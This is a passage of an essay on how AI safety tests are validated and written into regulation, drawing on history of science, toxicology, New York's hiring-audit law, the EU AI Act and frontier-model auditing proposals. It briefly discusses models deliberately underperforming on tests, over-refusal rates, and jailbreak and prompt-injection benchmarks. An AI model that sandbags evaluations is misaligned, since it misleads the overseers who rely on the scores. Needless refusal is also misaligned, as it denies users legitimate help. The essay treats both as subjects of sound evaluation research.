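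Scientists may also disagree about whether an instrument works at all. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed that a large aluminium bar was detecting about seven bursts of gravitational waves a day. Six other experiments found none. Weber criticised all six, and some of his critics found fault with five of them. To find out whether detectable waves reach the earth, physicists need a good detector, but to know a detector is good, they need to know whether it should be finding waves. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order* (1985). *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's handout on Collins's chapter, lists what physicists said they relied on instead, including a colleague's personality, nationality and university.

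A safety team faces the same regress if the old test flags 2% of a model's answers as unsafe and the new test flags 12%. The new test may be catching harmful answers that the old one misses, or it may be flagging harmless ones.

Weber's critics tried to break the regress by calibrating the detectors with electrostatic pulses. Their own detectors appeared at least as sensitive as his. Collins argues that this helped end the dispute only because Weber accepted that a pulse at one end of a bar was a fair substitute for a gravitational wave acting on the whole bar. In a later note, Collins adds that Weber could have defended his case for longer by rejecting the comparison.

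Safety testers can calibrate a test by planting failures. For example, a researcher could instruct models to underperform, as van der Weij and colleagues did, and check whether a new test detects it. This method has the weakness that Collins identified, because a model that underperforms on instruction may behave differently from one that learned to do so in training.

Collins's interviews are good evidence that physicists lacked a decisive check in the early 1970s, but not that one was impossible. As Feiten objects, scientists may fall back on reputation even when scientific criteria are available. Franklin (1999) also replied to the regress at length in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*. Collins denies having claimed that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. After physicists accepted a detection of gravitational waves, Collins (2016) wrote in *Gravitational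 waves and scientific realism* that people could now judge an experiment by its outcome. Safety testers have very few accepted outcomes against which to judge a test.

The history of the thermometer, which the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is more encouraging. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, early researchers needed a thermometer they could already trust. NYU's notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce a comparison of three thermometers that all read 0 at one fixed point and 100 at another. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. Their makers had set them to agree at the fixed points, so that agreement was no evidence that they would agree in between. Two safety tests may likewise agree about a model that refuses everything harmful and one that refuses nothing, yet disagree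 about the models in between, which are the ones people need to compare.

Agreement between rival instruments can be weak evidence too. Josiah Wedgwood measured kiln temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank, and other researchers rejected his scale in favour of their own. According to the NYU notes, Chang found that each of these other scales was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

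Chang recommends what he calls epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast summarises as starting from an imperfect position and using what you find to correct it. For example, people could tell by touch that early thermometers roughly worked. They could then use thermometers to show that touch can mislead, since the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one.

A safety team could first require a new test to agree with the old one only on extreme cases. It would then have people read the answers on which the two tests disagree, correct whichever test was wrong, and repeat the process. This would probably save C from being rejected. It would not reveal A's flaws, because A makes the same mistakes as the old test, so the team would have few disagreements to investigate.

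### Whose criteria?

The choice of a criterion can also favour some methods, and some people, over others. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) argue that an approach to AI and the criteria that favour it tend to gain influence together. One model may do better with little training data and another with a lot, so the winner depends on how much data the contest provides. ImageNet's 2010 contest had about 1.46 million images, against 19,737 in the better-established PASCAL VOC. In the sixteen months before AlexNet won at ImageNet, one deep learning team had already won four computer vision competitions, with much less effect on the field. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet mattered more partly because it persuaded researchers that progress would come from larger datasets and more computing power. Judging models under those conditions favours organisations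 that can afford the data and computing power, and it gives little weight to privacy or energy use.

ImageNet only partly supports the argument. Nobody entered a deep learning model in its contests in 2010 or 2011, so the researchers who lost in 2012 had accepted the rules before deep learning was winning. Much of the change in criteria came after deep learning won, so it cannot explain the win.

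Values are easier to see in safety tests, where models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones (over-refusal). Suppose one model answers 2% of harmful requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones, while another answers 5% and refuses 3%. If people send equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the first model is better only if one unsafe answer is worse than about 5.7 needless refusals. Using either a refusal test or an over-refusal test as the reference criterion decides how to weigh these errors without anyone having to discuss it.

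*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) describes a related problem in research on systems meant to learn autonomously. Even when a proposal departs from the usual design, evaluators judge it by criteria that assume that design. The paper recommends deriving the criteria from the ability claimed for a system. This requires a claim about how the ability works, and researchers have not agreed on how a language model produces honesty or harmlessness.

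Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a less demanding procedure from psychological testing. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw from a score, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. A new test then does not have to match the old one. Its designers might claim that a model gives dangerous answers to fewer than 5% of ordinary medical questions. They would have to show that their questions resemble the ones patients ask and that their grader recognises dangerous advice. If they could show only that the questions resemble those in English-language forums, they would have to limit the claim to questions of that kind.

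### Comparing a test with many others

Discriminant validity, the counterpart of convergent validity, means that a test correlates less strongly with tests of other things than with tests of the same thing. In the worked example, a separate test of *B* would correlate at 0.60 with A and at zero with C, which would reveal the flaw in A even if nobody knew the true level of safety. *Safetywashing* made this kind of check, with general ability as *B*. The check only works if someone already suspects the right trait.

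A committee that doesn't know which bias to suspect can compare each challenger with several existing tests. A test of *T* with its own, unrelated bias would correlate at 0.44 with A and 0.60 with C. If the committee averages the correlations with the incumbent and one such test, A still wins by 0.67 to 0.60. With two such tests, C moves slightly ahead, and its lead grows with each additional one. C wins only if the committee uses at least about two independently biased tests for every test that shares A's bias.

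Desai and colleagues took roughly this approach in September 2026. They used at most 1,000 questions from each of their 56 benchmarks and labelled every benchmark with one of eleven concepts, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings seemed to depend on answer format. For the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models, then compared pairs that shared a label with pairs that did not.

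Capability tests with the same label consistently gave similar results, but safety tests often did not. For bias, refusal and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), correlations between tests of the same kind were frequently near zero or negative, so a developer could look good or bad on "bias" depending on which test it chose. In bias tests, the benchmark's design affected rankings more than the subject did. A model's rank on one benchmark's gender questions was closer to its rank on that benchmark's race questions than to its rank on another benchmark's gender questions.

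They also studied the answers to individual questions. In the statistical model they used, the chance that AI model *i* gets question *j* right is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the AI model's ability and *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty. For each suitable pair of benchmarks, they fitted this once with a single ability per AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then checked how well each version predicted the 20% of answers they had held back. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, the separate abilities should add almost nothing.

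They measured the improvement with AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a wrong one. Among tests with the same label, using separate abilities raised AUC by 0.012 for capability tests and by 0.032 for safety tests. The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing refusal tests with over-refusal tests, which do measure different things. The gain was only 0.012 when ethics tests were paired with capability tests, so ethics scores may reflect little beyond general ability.

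The method can also identify individual tests that don't fit their label. DecodingTrust-Fair, a bias test, asks a model to predict from details such as race, gender and education whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and penalises differences between groups. It correlated more strongly with knowledge tests than with other bias tests, by 0.14 on average. A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger differences and so get a worse score. OR-Bench, by contrast, fitted its over-refusal label much better than any of the capability labels tried.

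Weak agreement between safety tests doesn't prove that they are bad. "Bias" may cover several problems, and Desai and colleagues assigned the labels themselves because benchmark papers often define their subject vaguely. They also did not remove the effect of general ability from these comparisons. Strong agreement can also mislead, since tests graded by a language model tended to agree with each other whatever their subject. A new test graded this way might look well supported for the same reason that A does.

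The study was also partly circular, because it used older results to decide which newer ones to trust. Desai and colleagues excluded the four format-sensitive benchmarks because their rankings of just three models disagreed with those from HELM, an older collection of benchmark results. The researchers did have good reason to suspect formatting errors.

### Comparing a test with real outcomes

A trial with people can check what readers conclude from a benchmark without relying on another benchmark. Leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, which raised the concern that the models could help novices do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned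 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked independently on tasks that stood in for skills relevant to biological misuse.

Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group, so the difference means very little. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. A separate panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

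The trial clearly shows that people overestimated how many novices would succeed, but it is less clear that they overestimated how much the models would help. Both sets of expectations implied that access would slightly more than double the success rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks after the trial, they estimated that access multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a doubling. People with access also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

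The written tests may have accurately measured what the models knew. But experts wrote the questions in technical language, while a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. Participants with access to the models often received incorrect details from them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If so, the mistake was to assume that a model that answers expert questions well also makes a novice capable.

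The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result will soon be out of date, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the findings to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and better-trained users might have got more out of them. A trial can therefore correct the conclusion people draw from a benchmark at one moment, but it cannot replace testing each new model.

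### When the old test was a mouse

Toxicologists have had to replace a test that everyone knew was only a proxy. To find out whether a chemical can cause a skin allergy, regulators have long relied on the local lymph node assay, in which technicians apply the chemical to the ears of mice and measure the growth of immune cells. One of the animal-free alternatives combines three laboratory tests, each covering a different step of the allergic reaction, and classifies a chemical by the result that two of them agree on.

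In 2021 the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted Guideline 497, which covers three such approaches. *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation* (Casati, Asturiol and colleagues, 2022) describes how experts checked them against mouse results for 168 chemicals. The experts used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of allergy-causing chemicals a method catches and the share of harmless ones it clears. The three approaches scored 80% to 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

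For 56 of the chemicals, the experts also had results from tests on human volunteers. Against these, the alternatives scored between 69% and 88%, while the mouse test scored only 58%. A method that reproduced every mouse result would have scored 100% against the mouse test and 58% against the human results. This is challenger A's problem in real data, and the experts could see it only because they had the human results.

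The title of *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals* suggests one possible bias. If the mouse test gives more false alarms for chemicals that dissolve in fat, an alternative that correctly clears them will seem to miss hazards when compared with it.

The comparison with human results also has weaknesses. The experts had usable human results for at most 11 harmless chemicals, so changing one verdict shifts the share correctly identified as harmless by at least nine percentage points. They also counted only predictions made with high confidence, which probably made the alternatives look more accurate than they are. Several of the people reporting the results work for organisations that helped write the guideline.

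Human data can also be wrong, as Herzler, Abedini and colleagues (2024) explain in *Use of human predictive patch test (HPPT) data*. Their database holds 2,277 results, most of them old. Researchers usually tried only one dose in each test, so a negative result may mean that the dose was too low. A result counted as positive if even one volunteer developed an allergy, so the chance of a positive result also depends on the number of volunteers. If a dose affects 1% of people, a test on 25 volunteers has a 22% chance of detecting the effect, and a test on 200 has an 87% chance. Herzler and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably quantify the uncertainty in these data.

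Even so, a flawed reference test can expose a bias in another test if the two have different flaws. Mouse biology does not affect human patch tests, and a low dose in an old human study does not affect the laboratory alternatives. According to *Assessing the sensitisation hazard of microbial pesticides*, updated OECD guidelines now recommend animal tests for skin allergy only as a last resort.

AI developers could build a small reference set in the same way, for example by having specialists review a random sample of real conversations and follow up on those that may have caused harm. Machine translation researchers have long used human judgement to choose between automatic metrics. A reference set for safety would be harder to build where specialists disagree, as the three psychiatrists did about suicide and self-harm.

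### What each route costs

| Route | Main cost | What it can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the incumbent | Running both tests on the same models | Rewards a shared bias |
| Planted failures | Making models that fail in known ways | Natural failures may look different |
| Repeated correction | People to review the disagreements in every round | Misses errors that both tests make |
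| Comparison with many tests | About 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips for Desai and colleagues | Many of the tests may share a format or a bias |
| Trial with people | Nearly 24,000 hours of scheduled laboratory time for Hong and colleagues | Too few successes, and models that are soon out of date |
| Existing records of outcomes | Experts to collect and check the records | Few cases, and errors in the records |

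Desai and colleagues published their data, so the designer of a new benchmark can compare it with many tests by running it on some of the same models and reusing the existing scores. Reducing the work needed for a trial is much harder. If 6.6% of novices succeed without help, a trial needs roughly 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

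Outcome data may also be too noisy to show which challenger is better. Suppose researchers record how much harm each model in the worked example causes in use. Luck and the mix of users strongly affect the harm, so the record reflects *T* plus noise with a variance of 9. C will then correlate with the recorded outcomes at 0.28 and A at 0.21. With 50 models, the standard error of the difference is about 0.12, so A could easily come out ahead by chance.

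Rare harms are harder still, because to be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 leads to serious harm, researchers would have to follow up about 30,000 conversations and find no cases. For a harm on the scale of a pandemic, nobody can wait for the outcome, so researchers have to measure something that comes earlier, such as whether novices succeed in a laboratory. They then have to assume that success in the laboratory predicts the harm, and no trial can safely check that assumption.

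## What happens when a test is written into law or an audit?

Once a law refers to a test, even a test shown to be better can replace it only if someone with legal authority changes the rule or decides that its wording already covers the new test. How hard this is depends on how the rule refers to the test. The rule may set a number, such as a minimum ratio between two hiring rates, require the state of the art without naming a method, or prescribe a procedure for choosing and running tests.

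### A number from 1978

The four-fifths rule in US employment law shows how a fixed number becomes outdated. Under guidelines on staff selection that federal agencies adopted in 1978, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice works against a group whether or not the employer intended it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which just passes.

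The ratio doesn't account for how many people applied. Suppose one employer hires 4,900 of 10,000 women and 6,000 of 10,000 men. The ratio is 0.82, which passes, even though the gap is 11 percentage points with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. A second employer hires two of five women and three of five men. Its ratio is 0.67, which fails, although hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. An employer that fills five posts from five men and five women always fails, because it can't divide five posts equally.

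The result also depends on whether people count acceptances or rejections. If a tool accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is a comfortable 0.92, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

The agencies knew about the problem with numbers, and their guidelines let them act on a smaller gap if it was statistically and practically significant, or disregard a larger one based on only a few people. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many of the federal laws on workplace discrimination, calls the 80% rule "merely a rule of thumb". But the 80% figure is much easier to remember than the exceptions, and Gerchick and colleagues report that the rule has widely shaped how auditors assess hiring software.

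### New York City's bias audits

In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to act on the results, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out.

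The city therefore set a formula but no pass mark. The 80% figure still matters because a published ratio below it could help someone sue the employer under another law.

The formula also has weaknesses. For tools that score candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144* (2023), Filippi and colleagues warned before enforcement began that this comparison misses differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 18 men and two women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.11. The city had already dropped an earlier formula that compared average scores, but Filippi and colleagues argued that neither version can reliably detect bias.

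Comparing every group with the most successful one can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose a tool treats ten groups of 100 applicants identically and selects half of all applicants. By chance, the highest group selection rate will be about 58% on average and the lowest about 42%. The lowest rate divided by the highest will be around 0.73, so this tool would usually appear to break the four-fifths rule.

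Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is weak evidence of discrimination, because each audit covers many groups and a low ratio can occur by chance. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone, which involve few groups and are less likely to produce a low ratio by chance. Real racial bias could produce the same pattern.

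Missing data make the ratios harder still to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Write *a* for the number of applicants known to belong to a group, *h* for the number of those whom the tool selected, and *x* for the number of applicants whose group nobody recorded. If all of the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between

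*h* / (*a* + *x*) and (*h* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 known women, the best group's rate is 50%, and 50 applicants are unknown. The audit reports a ratio of 0.9, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.6 if the unknown applicants were all women the tool rejected, or as high as 1.27 if they were all women it selected. Gerchick and colleagues used this method and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants were distributed across groups like the known ones. Both figures are worst cases, since they assume the tool rejected every unknown applicant. They show how often the audits can't rule out a ratio below 0.8, not how often the tools discriminate.

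Some audits hardly examined the tool. The city lets auditors use "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in which the candidates' scores came from a random number generator, which treats all groups equally by design. Employers may also pool data with other companies that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

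### Why a precise formula was hard to enforce

Outsiders could not tell which employers had to publish a ratio, although in principle anyone can check one that is published. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, for instance by giving its output more weight than any other criterion, and employers judge this for themselves. Two companies could use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

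Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier study (2.3%) were below 0.8. The 53% that Gerchick and colleagues reported can be compatible with this, because it is the share of reports with at least one ratio that low. The earlier study had 13 distinct reports, with about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about half of all reports that size will contain at least one.

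The published audits probably also show better results than the unpublished ones. Auditors told another research team that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, but its reasons are not known outside the company. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer with a bad result may therefore be better off breaking the audit law than complying with it.

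Enforcement was weak even where the documents were public. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies. The city department had identified one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Better statistics alone would not have fixed these problems, but enforcement may improve because the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

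### When the source of the number disappears

The federal government is now withdrawing the 1978 guidelines. In October 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to rescind the interpretive parts of its version, and planned for it to take effect in January 2027. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, these parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact and validating employment tests. Two other federal bodies had already moved to drop the guidelines.

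In June 2026, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are unconstitutional insofar as they hold employers liable for unequal effects alone. People had debated the rule's shortcomings for years without removing it. It may now be removed because the government disagrees with its purpose, not because someone found a better statistic.

The withdrawal would not end New York's audits, because the city never adopted the 80% threshold. Employers also remain liable for unequal effects under federal civil rights law, and New York State wrote the same principle into its own law in December 2025. Abolishing the EEO-1, a workforce report that larger employers file with the EEOC, could affect the audits more directly, because Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from that report. The EEOC sent the White House a final rule to abolish it on 9 November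 2026, but the text was still not public on 4 December, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026).

If the rule takes effect, the city will require results for categories from a report that no longer exists. The city could keep the old categories, but someone would have to decide to. Parties to financial contracts faced a similar problem when the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR ended and they needed a substitute. A rule can become outdated when something it refers to changes, even if the rule and its formula stay the same.

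### The EU's computing threshold

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a number to decide which models need extra safety testing. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of the total is

6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it needs 1.08 × 10²⁵ and is over.

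A developer can work out how much computing a training run will use before it starts, which is impossible with a benchmark score. Underperforming on a test or memorising its items doesn't change the figure. But it measures only the computing that went into a model, and developers may need less each year to produce the same abilities. Suppose the amount required halves every year. A dangerous ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, well below the threshold. Developers can also improve a model by letting it work longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. The threshold may also cover large models with no unusual abilities.

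The Act provides several ways to correct such errors. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below it. Article 51 also lets the Commission amend the threshold. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same article lets it supplement the benchmarks used to classify models. The Commission makes these changes through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. This is much faster than passing a new law, but the Commission still has to notice the problem and decide to act.

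Mistakes also do less harm here than in a rule on whether a developer may release a model. If the threshold wrongly catches a harmless model, its developer pays for some unnecessary tests. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, and the power to designate individual models exists for that case.

### Who decides what is state of the art?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't name a benchmark. Developers must also attack their own models to find weaknesses. The EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted and developers can choose to sign, also commits signatories to evaluations that are at least state of the art.

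The developer first chooses the tests and explains them to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can question the choice, demand more information or evaluate the model itself. If the Commission fines a developer, the EU's Court of Justice can review the decision. European standards bodies may later fill in some of the detail, since a developer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law.

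Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described the trade-off in its 1978 Kalkar decision, about a nuclear reactor, when it compared ways for a law to refer to technical knowledge. If a law refers to generally accepted rules of technology, officials only need to find out what most practitioners think, but the law will always lag behind new developments. If it refers to the state of the art, it keeps up better, but officials have to take sides in disputes among experts.

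Experts disagree about a lot in AI testing. If the AI Office prefers a newer test that flags more answers than the developer's old one, it has to show that the newer test is more accurate and not just stricter, which is hard without an accepted criterion. The developer could reply that most of its rivals use the old test too. If the AI Office accepted this argument, copying a rival's list of benchmarks would become a legal defence as well as a way to save work. An official list of retired benchmarks, which San Joaquin and colleagues propose, would at least weaken that defence for the tests on it.

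Article 55's open clause still makes tests easier to replace than a law that names one. If a law had required developers to report results on the bias test BBQ, they would have had to keep running it after researchers found that its accuracy score partly reflects reasoning. Under Article 55, a developer can switch tests as soon as it can defend the new one.

### Standards for the process

Some standards regulate how an organisation manages its work and include no test. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers management systems for AI. A company that wants a certificate must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct the failures it finds. An outside certifier checks whether it does these things.

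The standard doesn't list benchmarks or set a maximum rate of unsafe answers. Two chatbot companies could both hold a certificate even if one accepts an unsafe rate of 1% and the other accepts 10%, provided each assessed the risk and followed its own procedure. A certificate is therefore poor evidence that a particular model is safe. The standard does require companies to choose measurement methods that give valid results, so a certifier could object to a contaminated test. But a certifier that knows little about AI testing will find it easier to check that a report exists than to judge the test. Michael Power described this kind of ritual in British auditing.

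NIST's draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, deals with the tests more directly, covering how to choose a benchmark for a stated purpose, run it and report the results. The guide is voluntary, sets no pass mark and doesn't require an outside examiner. If a tester followed it closely and reported that a model was dangerous, the developer could still release the model without departing from the guide.

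Neither document names a test, so a company can replace a flawed one as soon as someone exposes the flaw. It can also replace a sound test with an easier one if it records a plausible reason.

| What the rule refers to | What outsiders can check | How the test changes | How the rule tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | Which side of the line a result falls on, if they can get the data | Officials amend the rule | The number stops matching the harm |
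| The state of the art | Little, without expert judgement | Developers or regulators adopt a better test | Common practice passes for the best practice |
| A process | Whether the company followed and recorded its procedure | The company revises its procedure | Good records hide a poor test |

A fixed number is the most predictable of these, but New York's experience shows that a predictable rule isn't always enforced. The city could have made its law much easier to enforce without changing the formula, by deciding for itself which tools the law covers and requiring employers to file their audits in one public place. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository like this, partly because employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. An open clause would benefit from the same measures. If developers had to file the name and version of every test with its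 full results, outsiders could see who had switched to an easier test.

### Auditing the leading developers

The most detailed proposal for auditing the companies with the most capable models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), also leaves the choice of test open. Outside experts would choose their own metrics instead of confirming results on tests the company had selected. They would verify developers' claims about safety and security using confidential information such as training records and staff interviews. They would examine the whole company as well as its models, since a model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

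Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from level 1, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to level 4, where auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even a good audit still depends partly on the company's honesty.

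One proposal for dealing with outdated tests is to attach conditions to each finding. An auditor might conclude that a model answers fewer than 5% of harmful requests unsafely, provided that the grader catches at least 60% of unsafe answers. If a new version of the model writes differently and the grader catches only 20% of its unsafe answers, the finding lapses automatically, without anyone having to amend a law or admit a mistake. But someone must keep checking the condition, which in this example means labelling more answers by hand.

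The proposal relies mostly on comparisons with other industries. Several of its contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. The contributors acknowledge that auditing could become a formality. To prevent this, they want a body to oversee AI auditors, like the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

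Another approach is to require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An AI developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards would stop people from using that ability, or that monitoring would catch misuse in time. The developer would then have to explain why each test supports its claim, much as in the procedure that Freiesleben and Zezulka adapted from psychological testing.

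A safety case lets a developer use a better test without waiting for the rule to change, but the regulator must find any weak step in a long technical argument, which is difficult. New York's department overlooked most of the potential problems in its bias audits, which were only short statistical summaries. A regulator with similar resources would probably accept a weak safety case if it was well written.

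Who pays auditors may matter as much as which test they use. Wright and colleagues cite research on pollution audits, including a 2013 experiment by Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

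Brundage and colleagues likewise want alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. Random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy for AI audits, but the repeat measurements would be harder. A second inspector in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. An AI auditor checking a colleague's work would need access to the same version of the model and a test whose results both auditors accepted.

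## What gets a new evaluation method adopted?

New tests tend to spread when well-known people back them, when they take little money or effort to use, and when their results are easy to understand. Evidence that people prefer the more valid test is much weaker. Nobody keeps a record of who uses which safety test, so researchers who study adoption mostly count citations.

### Prominent authors and working code

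In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for every safety benchmark on three subjects that appeared between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and November 2024. They found 31, of which 13 covered hallucination (false answers that sound plausible), 12 jailbreaks and 6 prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). For comparison, they collected 382 other papers on the same subjects.

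Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the example scripts for each of 31 benchmarks, with a limit of four hours, and Chu and colleagues kept the better result. Twelve benchmarks (39%) ran unmodified, nine ran after changes, three never ran and seven had no code to run. Chu and colleagues say that the other 61% need modifications, but that figure includes the ten that never ran or had no code.

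Their main measure of adoption was citation density, the average number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. It had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the highest h-index among a benchmark's authors. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Citation density was also higher for benchmarks whose code ran than for those without accessible code, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap (p = 0.004).

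Only three benchmarks had code that never ran, too few to show that working code attracts more citations than broken code. Benchmarks whose code ran only after changes did not differ significantly in citations from those without code.

Chu and colleagues also scored the code with Pylint, a program that checks for errors and poor style, and with several other measures of quality and upkeep. None of these scores correlated significantly with adoption, but the study could easily have missed a moderate link. With 27 public repositories, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to count as significant, and the threshold was higher here because the researchers corrected for running many tests. The study also didn't measure whether the benchmarks tested what they claimed to. Code quality doesn't establish that, since a benchmark can run perfectly with a wrong answer key.

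The correlation between authors' h-index and adoption doesn't show that fame causes adoption, either. A famous name may draw attention to a weak benchmark, but prominent researchers may also choose better questions or have more money to test many models. Chu and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations. That would require comparing equally good benchmarks by authors with different reputations, and researchers have no accepted measure of benchmark quality.

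Citation counts are a poor measure of how much a benchmark is used. An author may cite a benchmark as background or to criticise it, while a company may run one before a release without citing it. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) checked 365 papers that cited a sample of 20 general AI datasets, and found that only a small fraction reported results on the dataset they cited. Suppose 300 papers cite one benchmark and 15 of them run it, while 60 papers cite another and 30 of them run it. The first has five times as many citations but half as many users.

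Researchers who use the same benchmark may run different versions of it. In Chu and colleagues' study, six repositories had problems with the software library that connects to OpenAI's models, and the two testers fixed them in different ways. If other researchers also make different fixes, they will publish scores for the same benchmark that can't be properly compared.

### Most benchmarks never spread

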